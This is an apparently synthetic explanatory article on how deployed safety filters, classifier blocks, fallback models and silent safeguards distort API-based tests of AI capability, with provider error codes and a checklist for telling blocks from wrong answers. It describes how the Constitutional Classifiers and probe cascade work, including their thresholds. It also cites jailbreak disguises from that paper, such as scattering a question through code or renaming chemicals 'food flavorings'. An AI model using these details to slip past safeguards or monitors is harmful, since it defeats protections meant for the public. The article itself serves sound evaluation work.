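# Safety Filters as a Confound When AI Capabilities Are Tested Through an API

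## Whether an API test measures the model or the deployed system

Researchers outside an AI company usually test its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions to the company's servers and receive replies. The company may also run safety filters that check for dangerous content and can block an answer the model would otherwise have given. A test score may therefore reflect the model's abilities, the company's filtering, or both.

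On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new language model under two names, which gave outsiders an unusually clear view of the problem. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mostly organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, the two have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

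Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same trained model, but Anthropic recorded different scores for them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an AI carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards, which pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On OSWorld-Verified, where the AI operates a desktop computer, both scored 85.0%.

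Mythos 5 is the same model behind fewer filters, rather than the bare model. The system card describes it as the version "without safeguards", but Anthropic's launch announcement describes the safeguards as lifted "in some areas", which depend on the customer. The security partners get a version without the cybersecurity filters, while the planned version for biologists drops the biology and chemistry filters and keeps the cybersecurity ones.

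Anthropic kept this arrangement after the first pair. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, both describe one model in two forms. Choosing a smaller model does not avoid the issue. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists models with filters that can decline a request, from the Fable line down to Claude Haiku 5.5.

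### The terms

The *model* is the trained network. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same model because they share the same weights. *Model capability* is what the network can do when nothing outside it blocks, alters or replaces its output. The *deployed system* is the model plus the filters, routing and access rules between it and its users. Fable 5, as paying customers use it, is a deployed system.

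A *filter*, or deployment-layer safeguard, is any component outside the model's ordinary answering that screens, blocks, cuts short, alters or reroutes the model's inputs or outputs. Fable 5's filters include what Anthropic calls classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can prevent the main model from responding. One of them covers cybersecurity and reacts to requests for help writing malware.

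A *block* occurs when a filter withholds or cuts off the model's answer. For example, if a biology student sends Fable 5 a question about a laboratory method through the API and it triggers the biology classifier, the student gets back an empty reply with a label naming biology as the reason. This can happen even when the student has a good purpose. Anthropic warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can also trigger this category.

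To the user, a *model refusal* looks similar to a block by a classifier, but the model writes it itself, in ordinary prose such as "I can't help with that", and no outside component intervenes. Anthropic's developer pages confusingly use the word "refusal" for blocks as well. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes blocks by a classifier from cases where the model itself declines.

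The distinction between refusals and filter blocks matters because a tendency to refuse is learned in training and stays with the weights, whereas a block disappears when the same weights are run without the filter. Even with every filter switched off, a model may therefore decline to attempt a task. For this reason, Anthropic did part of its biology testing on a "helpful-only" version, which had the trained tendency to refuse removed.

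A *fallback* occurs when another model, usually a less capable one, responds to a blocked request. For example, if someone using Fable 5 in Anthropic's web app asks for help breaking into a server and the cybersecurity classifier flags the request, Opus 4.8 responds instead and the app notifies the user of the switch. Opus 4.8 may answer fully, answer partially or refuse.

The *harness* is the software that sends test items to a model, runs any tools the model needs and records the results. Inspect, a free harness from the UK AI Security Institute (a British government body that tests advanced models), can run the same test on models from many companies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of harness. An evaluation harness runs the test from end to end, and an agent harness lets the model act by feeding it the results of its commands and asking for the next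 step. The article adds that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the agent harness and the model together. A score therefore depended on more than the model's weights even before companies put filters in front of their models.

### The path of a test item

Most of the tests at issue are automated evaluations. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines these as tests in which a machine, often another language model, grades the responses. Because nobody reads each answer as it comes in, large tests are affordable, but an odd result can enter an average unnoticed.

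The introductory page for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a small example that shows the parts. A dataset holds test items, each with an input and a target. In one item the input is a very short story in which a character called Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, followed by a question about where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry". A component called a solver sends the input to the model and collects the output, and a scorer compares that output with the target. Nothing about Hannah's sweater should alarm a filter. An item on viruses or software flaws takes exactly the same route, with more ways to go wrong:

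1. The harness turns the item into a prompt, sometimes adding instructions or tools. A badly written item can spoil the result before the model has seen it. Anthropic's engineers describe tasks in Terminal-Bench that required a script without giving a location for the file, while the automatic checks looked for it in one particular place. A model could write a working script and still fail.
2. The prompt goes to the provider's API. An overloaded server, a cap on the number of requests or a failed check on the input can produce an error message in place of an answer.
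3. Filters screen the exchange. A block can come before the model has produced anything or partway through its answer. Either way the filter has determined what the tester receives.
4. The model writes. Ability enters the story at this point, though the model may still spend its turn on a refusal.
5. A response travels back to the harness. If the tester has switched fallback on, the text may be the work of a different model from the one whose name is on the test.
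6. The grader gives a mark. A simple text match can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording. And if the grader is a language model, it may sit behind a filter of its own, so the harness lets testers set a separate rule for what happens when the grader's request meets a block.

A block at the third step concerns testers most because of how it is scored at the sixth. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* documentation page explains that Inspect treats a block as ordinary output by default. The item goes on to the scorer and typically gets zero because the output lacks the expected answer, such as "pantry" or a working program. That score looks the same as one from a genuine failure.

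Safety filters are more likely to interrupt long tasks than short ones because they check every request. A model needs one request to answer the question about the sweater, but may need dozens to repair a piece of software. Unless the tester has arranged for retries, a simple Inspect agent stops at the first block and the unfinished task goes to the scorer, even if the model had already done most of the work.

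With fallback, the item has an answer, possibly a correct one, but Opus 4.8 wrote some or all of it, and it counts toward Fable 5's results unless the tester separates it out. The response does record the switch. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that in the first days after the release, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the new model or a lesser one under the same name.

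### Why a filter is a confound

A confound is a factor, other than the one under study, that affects the result and differs between the things being compared. Suppose a school sets exams in chemistry and history, and a supervisor collects the chemistry papers halfway through. The low chemistry marks that result may be accurate for what the pupils wrote, but they can't show whether the pupils know less chemistry than history, because only the chemistry exam was cut short.

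Ordinary noise is easier to correct. Anthropic changed its harness for Terminal-Bench partly because the old one had 2.7 times as many timeouts at one setting, which made the scores harder to interpret. Some timeouts are random. An item that a server error ruins on one attempt may run normally on the next, so an average over several attempts moves towards the right figure. Anthropic's standard practice is to average over five attempts.

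Repeating a test item does little to get past a filter. In *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic tells developers that resending a blocked request to the same model will usually bring another block, so five attempts at such an item tend to give five zeros. The resulting score is consistent and looks precise, but it doesn't measure the model's ability. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails an item on every one of many attempts, the item is most likely broken. A filter produces the same pattern of failures on an item that works.

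Anthropic's summary of the June results shows that the classifiers affect some subjects more than others. Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do. The effect can also differ within a subject, as it does for two programming tests, SWE-bench Pro and ProgramBench. On SWE-bench Pro, which involves repairing real software projects, Fable 5 came within 0.3 percentage points of Mythos 5. ProgramBench requires the AI to rebuild a program from its finished, machine-readable form, a skill that is also useful for attacking software. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. An outsider who ran ProgramBench on Fable 5 with no fallback would have learned almost nothing about the model's programming ability, because the score would mostly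 have reflected the filter.

Filters also confound comparisons between companies and between versions of a model. If one company filters biology questions strictly and another hardly at all, a ranking of their models on biology partly reflects their filtering policies. Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to let the newer version look for weaknesses in source code, and it reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. If a security score rises from one version to the next, the model may have improved, the filter may have been loosened, or both, and a tester with access only to the public API sees the combined effect.

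### Two quantities

Evaluators can usefully measure both model capability, which is what the trained network can do without interference, and what the deployed system delivers to users, including blocks and substitutions. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. Reporting only a "Fable 5 score" invites that confusion because readers can't tell which was measured.

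Whether to test the model or the deployed system depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital choosing an assistant for its laboratory staff needs to test the deployed system, because answers that the filters block are of no use to it. Someone worried about a thief copying the weights needs to test the model, because the filters would stay on the company's servers. For similar reasons, people disregard the filters when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. Anthropic switches between the two. In the June system card, it chose Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for each test according to the context, and marked which one it used.

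*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in *The Batch*, is more pessimistic. It argues that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public cannot reach, and that a score with them may not stay accurate, since Anthropic can retune them at any time. Both points are correct, but they are objections to using a score for the wrong purpose. A tester who wants to know what the network can do can use the score without classifiers, even though the public cannot reach that version. Retuning does matter to a customer, who can deal with it by dating the test and running it again.

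Whether 88.0 or 84.3 is the right Terminal-Bench score depends on the question. The 88.0 measures what the network can do at a terminal, while the 84.3 is more useful to someone who plans to use Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering blocked requests, as in Anthropic's apps. On the main developer API, this fallback is off by default, and a customer who leaves it off is using a different deployed system, which neither score measures.

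## How deployed safeguards block, cut off or reroute a response

Companies that sell access to AI models usually run several safety checks in sequence. Some examine the customer, some the question, and some the answer while the model is still writing it. Any of them can spoil a test item, but a check on the tester's account can also affect everything the tester sends afterwards.

### Checks on the account

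According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. A firm that builds products on the API can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI cut off one person instead of the whole firm. OpenAI cannot currently reverse a block on an individual identifier.

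Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rerouted individual suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests to that model until the user obtained clearance or the restriction lapsed.

Account rules undermine the assumption behind most benchmarks that each item is a separate trial. If a virology test pushes an organisation over the limit, the organisation's geography questions fail too, so the order of the items can change the score.

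Account status can also loosen the filters. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals fewer classifier refusals, and Anthropic is building "account trust signals" into its safeguards, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Two testers who send the same item on the same day may therefore get different results.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that lets OpenAI make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model then declines a broader range of dual-use requests from those users, meaning requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate ends. These are model refusals, but another customer might not get them for the same requests.

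### Screening the question and the answer

Anthropic's current filters descend from a design described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and forbid. For example, it allowed explaining school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then used the list to write many sample questions and answers, and the team trained two classifiers on them.

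The input classifier checks the whole prompt, while the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a set threshold, the system stops the answer, but it cannot retract text that has already reached the user. During early testing, a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

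Filters that checked questions and answers separately missed some attacks. Attackers scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, or told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with its question. It reduced serious breaches from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts.

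Using the same tricks to get legitimate test items past a filter would replace one confound with another, because the tricks make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the plain questions, and 49% and 32.3% on the disguised ones.

### Fable 5's two-stage cyber safeguard

The exchange classifier was itself a language model, and running it on every message took a lot of computation. The 2026 design therefore puts a much lighter check, called a probe, in front of it. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single score for how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has already computed the activations, scoring them adds almost no work. For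 one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard on this design. Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to write a program that breaks into a web browser:

1. The probe scores the exchange, as it does all of Fable 5's traffic.
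2. If the score is low, nothing further happens. A request like this one should score high, so the system escalates it to a second classifier, a separate language model trained for the job.
3. The system combines the second classifier's verdict with the probe's.
4. If the combined result is over the limit, the system blocks the exchange. Otherwise Fable 5 answers as usual.

In the version that guarded an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combination was a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

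final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore still affects the outcome after it escalates a request. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the two together caught more attacks than either did alone.

Escalation seldom leads to a block. In a month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. Science questions may be affected more than average, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

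OpenAI's biology filter also has two tiers, but its first tier sorts by topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this tier as a fast classifier that determines whether the content is related to biology at all. Under that design, a harmless question about photosynthesis should go on to the second tier along with a dangerous one about viruses.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated systems, with extra weight on long tasks carried out by agents. The classifier is meant to cover dual-use work, so blocking a request for an attack program is not strictly a false positive, even when the request comes from a security consultant with a client's permission, but it still leaves a tester with a missing answer.

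### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and its developer has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Better training can reduce this tradeoff, but as long as some harmless questions score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold can block every harmful question without also blocking some harmless ones.

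Sharma and colleagues set three limits on mistaken refusals in advance. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The filter could add at most half a percentage point of mistaken refusals on real multi-turn conversations with chatbots, and at most five percentage points on a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On single questions, the limit was 5%.

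The prototype was designed mainly to stop attacks. The version that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covering the same range of weapons refused about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal rate therefore depends on the range of forbidden topics as well as the threshold.

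Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with three successors:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

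Anthropic's summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% for the final design. The drop is closer to a third when measured from the older design's 0.073% in the table, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The big gain was in computing costs, which the new system increases by only about 1%.

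These rates are also a poor guide to how often a filter will refuse requests in a specialised test. Most traffic has nothing to do with viruses or malware, so a filter can refuse 0.05% of all requests and still refuse a large share of a virology benchmark. Fable 5's filters are also broader than the ones in the table. Anthropic says it prioritised robustness and coverage to release the model sooner, and that it would improve precision later.

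### Cloud hosts and moderation endpoints

Many customers reach these models through a cloud company instead of the developer's own API, and the two routes may have different filters. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. In the interval, two testers using the same model through different hosts could face different biology filters.

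Cloud companies also run their own filters. In 2025, Microsoft by default screened both prompts and answers for the OpenAI models it hosted. Amazon sold Bedrock Guardrails, which applied rules set by the customer. Google's Gemini API combined filters that developers could adjust with fixed protections, such as those against child abuse material. These filters all withhold text, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI also send some flagged requests to weaker models. A tester who is blocked while using a model through a cloud host has to find out whose filter caused it.

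A moderation endpoint, unlike a filter, scores text without blocking it. OpenAI's, for example, is a separate service that takes a piece of text and returns a score for each type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If a shop sends every customer's message to the endpoint before its chatbot answers, the shop's programmers decide which scores are too high and what to do about them. This check applies when a benchmark is run through the shop's chatbot, but not when the same benchmark calls the underlying model directly.

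### What the tester gets back

In the simplest case, a safeguard blocks the response before any output appears. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs extra checks. The text starts to arrive late but otherwise normal if the answer passes, and no text appears if it fails. On a timed task, the delay alone could lower the score.

A filter can also cut the answer off partway. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. A test harness that keeps it may mark a half-written program as a failure, or give full marks to an answer that stated its conclusion in the first line.

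With a visible fallback, the model that responds instead depends on the original model and the subject. For Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, Anthropic currently passes biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and offensive security requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, but it answers biology questions itself, under filters similar to Opus 4.8's. The system blocks attempts to extract Opus 5's private reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy, rather than passing them to another model.

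The effect of a block also depends on whether the harness streams the response. If it does and the filter is triggered midway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so the answer comes from two models. If the harness waits for the complete answer, the API discards the partial text and the weaker fallback model writes the whole answer. The same block on the same item may therefore lead to different scores.

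When the fallback model receives too many requests at once, the API also skips it and returns the original block. A tester who runs hundreds of items in parallel may get fallback answers for some and empty replies for others, depending on traffic rather than on the items.

OpenAI has handled the switch between models in more than one way. Vaughan wrote in April 2026 that Codex rerouted flagged requests automatically and displayed a notice. According to a later OpenAI help page, GPT-5.6 users see a message that their request needs extra safety checks, with an option to retry on a faster model that may be less capable. A tester who declines keeps the original model but may wait longer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, so results from one do not apply to the other.

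#### Sticky routing

After a conversation on Anthropic's API falls back to a weaker model, later requests in it go straight to that model if they have fallback switched on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it is meant to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably be blocked again. The API keeps this routing in place for about an hour by storing a fingerprint of the conversation's text and the name of the model that answered.

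If a test consists of ten linked questions and the filter reacts to the third, the fallback model may answer the remaining seven as well, even if none of them would have triggered the filter. Anthropic warns that the routing is not guaranteed, so the original model may also return at any point. Because the fingerprint depends on the text, a new attempt that opens with the same words could also go directly to the weaker fallback model. Repeated attempts at one item may therefore be less independent than they look.

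Similarly, after a switch, the chat apps stay on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

### Silent alteration

For a short time in June 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic did not want competitors to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work on such models, which it feared might lack adequate protections.

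*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (June 2026) quotes the original system card's passage on this safeguard, which listed three possible methods. The essay also notes that Anthropic's launch announcement didn't mention the safeguard.

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- *Steering vectors* add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
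- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves, without retraining the whole network.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, thought this was the first time the company had announced such a safeguard.

Researchers objected within hours of the release on 9 June. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the reversal the next day and quoted a spokesperson's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card. Anthropic now handles such requests like flagged cybersecurity requests, with a visible fallback or a labelled block.

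There was a reasonable argument for secrecy. Some automated jailbreaking methods send thousands of slightly different prompts and keep the ones that the filter misses. Attackers can learn which attempts failed from a visible block, but they learn very little from a slightly worse answer. Anthropic could therefore apply a silent safeguard to fewer people, and it warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

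A visible safeguard is better for evaluators than a silent one, even if it makes more mistakes. They can count the visible blocks, report them and calculate a second score without the affected items. When a company alters answers silently, the reply carries the right model's name, finishes normally and contains a plausible attempt at the task. Evaluators can't tell from the reply whether the answer was weakened or the model failed on its own. They could look for an unexpected dip in scores on tasks about training large models, but a model that is bad at those tasks would show the same dip. A convincing check would require comparison with an unaltered copy of the model, which only the company could supply.

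According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures of reasoning, which an outside tester could easily have attributed to the model. Anthropic was also tracking signs of apparent distress in the model at the time, and reports that the launched version did not increase them.

Because the safeguard affected only three requests in ten thousand, it would hardly have changed scores on a general benchmark. But a test of whether AI can do advanced AI research consists largely of the kind of work the safeguard targeted. A low score on such a test might have suggested that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI development, when in fact the company had weakened it on those tasks.

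Silent alteration also makes it harder to separate the model from the deployed system. A classifier that blocks an answer is clearly outside the model, but steering and added training change the network's own computation. The resulting performance is still not model capability in the sense used here, because the company switches the change on for some requests and the same weights perform better without it.

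### Why agents meet more filters

An agent reads far more text than its user types, and Anthropic's filters check all of it, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services. A tester might make a harmless request, such as asking an agent to find out why a company's website went down last month, and the agent might then open a security bulletin whose sample attack code triggers the filter.

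The bulletin then stays in the conversation. Anthropic warns app users that switching back to Fable 5 may trigger another fallback if the request that caused the first one is still in the conversation. The same can happen during an agent's task, since each new step builds on the earlier ones.

If each request had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, an agent that needed 50 requests would have about a 40% chance of being blocked at least once. Real blocks cluster on certain subjects, so the chance would be lower for most tasks and much higher for a few.

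ExploitBench tests whether an agent can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, which Fable 5's cyber filter is designed to prevent. In Anthropic's results, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a Fable 5 run that ended at the block could still earn points for the model's earlier work. Its score would then depend partly on how quickly the filter reacted.

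Agents can also set off safeguards through their own behaviour. When external users run GPT-6 Astra with tools, OpenAI always monitors it for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its user's interests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also mentions monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. If an agent on a routine office task tries to open files it has no permission to use, such a monitor could end the run. The tester would then see an unfinished task, even though no biology or cybersecurity filter covers its subject.

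## How to tell a filter block from a wrong answer

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a test item, the API returns status code 200, which means the request succeeded, instead of an error code in the 400s or 500s. Test software that checks only for errors therefore does not detect the block. On its default settings, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software then usually gives the item a zero.

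Suppose a tester gives Fable 5 forty virology questions with no fallback. The filter blocks ten of them, and the model gets six of the others wrong, so the results file shows sixteen zeros. To tell the blocks from the wrong answers, the tester needs the metadata returned with each reply, which a harness that saves only the text discards.

### What each provider sends back

When a filter blocks a reply, Anthropic's API sets the stop reason, the field that records why a reply ended, to `refusal`. A second field names the policy area: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (work on competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (requests to reproduce the model's private reasoning), or `general_harms` (other violations). This second field can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal, so software should check the stop reason first. Checking for an empty reply isn't enough, because a reply blocked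 partway through can still contain text.

Testers can trigger the `reasoning_extraction` category by accident. Test prompts often ask a model to write down its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic lists scratchpad sections and "reasoning" fields among the common triggers. A harness that adds such an instruction to every item could trigger blocks even on arithmetic questions. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt.

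Other companies use different fields, and some return an error where Anthropic returns a success:

| Route to the model | Filter block | Refusal written by the model | Sign that another model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | HTTP 200, stop reason `refusal`, usually with a category | Ordinary text | `fallback` marker in the reply; `fallback_message` in the usage record; `model` field |
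| OpenAI Responses API | Status `incomplete` with reason `content_filter`, or an error such as `cyber_policy`, `bio_policy` or `invalid_prompt` | Separate content type, `refusal` | `model` field |
| Gemini, generateContent | HTTP 200, with a `blockReason` for the prompt or a `finishReason` such as `SAFETY` or `RECITATION` for the answer | Ordinary text | `modelVersion` field |
| Gemini, Interactions API | HTTP 400, code `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` | Ordinary text | – |
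| Azure OpenAI | Error naming the category that triggered the filter | Ordinary text, possibly with status `incomplete` | – |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Stop reason `refusal`, as on Anthropic's API | Ordinary text | `fallback` marker, if the tester's own software handles the switch |

OpenAI uses "refusal" for a decline that the model wrote itself and `content_filter` for a filter's intervention, whereas Anthropic uses "refusal" for the filter's intervention. A tester who counts "refusals" in both sets of logs would be comparing how often Anthropic's filter intervenes with how often OpenAI's model declines.

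Anthropic has changed its account of the `refusal` stop reason. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals produce it. Anthropic's current guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, says that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. The current guide is the better basis for new tests. In logs from June, a `refusal` with no category could be either a classifier block or the model's own refusal, and a careful tester would leave it unresolved.

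#### OpenAI's error codes

OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists `bio_policy` as an error code alongside technical ones such as `server_error`. The code `cyber_policy` can mean either that OpenAI blocked a single request, which happens only to organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, or that it has temporarily withdrawn a user's or organisation's access to the model. One such error indicates a blocked item, but an unbroken run of them probably means that the tester has lost access and that the later items are uninformative.

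The error code `invalid_prompt` can indicate a policy block, although its name suggests a formatting mistake. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a user pasted an error with this code and the message that the prompt may violate the usage policy. The message is worth saving along with the code. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, the same code also covers prompts that are too long. A tester using such a gateway can lose distinctions that the original provider made.

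#### Google's codes for safety and for recited text

Google's *Safety and content filters* lists a separate code for each type of filter. `SAFETY` comes from the customer-adjustable filters for harmful content. `SPII` concerns sensitive personal information, and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually concerns child abuse material. `RECITATION` means that the answer may repeat text from an existing source, so the concern is copying rather than harm.

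A recitation stop can still ruin a test item. The developer of a legal assistant complained on Google's forum, in a post titled *finishReason*, that answers about users' own contracts and leases kept stopping midway. The reply also lacked a field that the software expected, so the program crashed and the user saw a generic error. In a benchmark, the same failure would be recorded as a technical fault.

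Some of Google's codes don't show whether a safety filter was responsible. According to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, a prompt blocked for the reason `OTHER` may be in an unsupported language or may contain harmful content. But `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` means the model tried to use a tool and got the format wrong, so it should count against the model.

Google also reports blocks differently in its two interfaces. With generateContent, a blocked request returns HTTP status 200 with the reason inside the reply, according to an answer in the forum thread *FinishReason*. Google's *Safety settings* specifies a 400 error for the newer Interactions API. A harness that switches from generateContent to the Interactions API may start to record the same blocks as errors instead of wrong answers, so the score could change even if the model and the filter don't. The Interactions code `safety` covers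 both blocked prompts and blocked answers, so it doesn't show whether the model had written anything.

#### Cloud hosts

When Microsoft's filter on Azure catches a prompt or an answer, Microsoft returns an error that names the content category. Microsoft can also block a customer's whole installation. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported such a block on a platform where medical students uploaded study material. The error was a 403 "Forbidden", which a test harness could easily misclassify as a bad password, and only the error's message mentioned the content policy.

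The signals conflicted in one Azure case. A customer who had switched off the content filters still got a stock apology and the status `incomplete`. The apology looks like a refusal by the model, while the status suggests an interruption from outside. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, thought the model itself was the likely cause.

Anthropic documents the same stop reason for Claude on Amazon Bedrock as for its own API. Amazon's Guardrails are a separate filter, so a response without that stop reason may still have been blocked.

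Even when a block is clearly labeled, a tester can often tell that a filter stepped in but rarely whether it was a probe, an input classifier or an output classifier. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran a biosecurity benchmark on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that every refusal appeared as a single API-level block, with little indication of the cause.

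### Classifying an item

The order of the checks matters because one reply can fit several descriptions. For instance, an evaluator who didn't first check which model wrote a reply would mistake a fallback model's wrong answer for the tested model's own.

1. **Technical error.** The harness received an error and no usable reply. An overloaded server (503) or too many requests (429) calls for a pause and another attempt, as Google's *Troubleshooting guide* recommends. The code needs checking before the retry, because the same status number can have innocent and policy-related causes. OpenAI uses 403 for requests from unsupported countries, and also for conversations that its safety monitor has stopped.
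2. **Block before output.** The reply carries a block signal and no model has written anything. On Anthropic's API the content is empty and the count of output tokens is zero. On generateContent the reply has a `blockReason`.
3. **Mid-answer block.** The reply carries a block signal, but the model had started to write. Google deletes the blocked text, so the answer may be empty here too. A `finishReason` such as `SAFETY` shows that the filter acted on an answer and not on the prompt.
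4. **Fallback answer.** The reply ends normally, but the usage record shows that a different model wrote some or all of it. The entry `fallback_message` is not enough by itself, because it also appears when the fallback model declines. In that case the stop reason is still `refusal`, and the item is a block.
5. **Model refusal in text.** The tested model wrote the reply and declined the task. OpenAI labels these replies. Elsewhere a person or a grading model has to read the text. Partial refusals are harder to spot. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer some dual-use questions in general terms and to leave out dangerous detail, which a grader may mark as an incomplete answer.
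6. **Truncation by length.** The model reached the limit on output, which Google marks as `MAX_TOKENS` and OpenAI as `max_output_tokens`. The text can be completely empty. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes replies in which the model spent its whole allowance on private reasoning and never began the visible answer. A run with a higher limit shows whether length was the problem.
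7. **Genuine wrong answer.** The tested model wrote a complete reply, nothing interrupted it, and it is wrong.

A sample reply published by Anthropic shows why the fourth check is necessary. Its stop reason is the usual one for a finished answer, and its text is a polite greeting. Only the marker, the model field and the usage record show that the model was switched. The usage record lists zero output tokens for Fable 5, then 264 for Opus 4.8.

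A tester evaluating an agent has to run these checks on every request, not just the last one. A wrong final answer belongs in the seventh group only if no filter interfered earlier in the task.

### What Inspect records

Inspect relabels Anthropic's `refusal` as `content_filter` and keeps the category. It also counts blocks as a test runs. A tester who wants a more noticeable warning can switch on `fail_on_refusal`, which turns each block into an error that includes the model, its role in the test and the category.

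With that setting, a block on the third item would end a run of five hundred, because Inspect stops the whole test at the first error by default. To keep the test running and collect the failed items, the tester also has to set Inspect to continue after errors.

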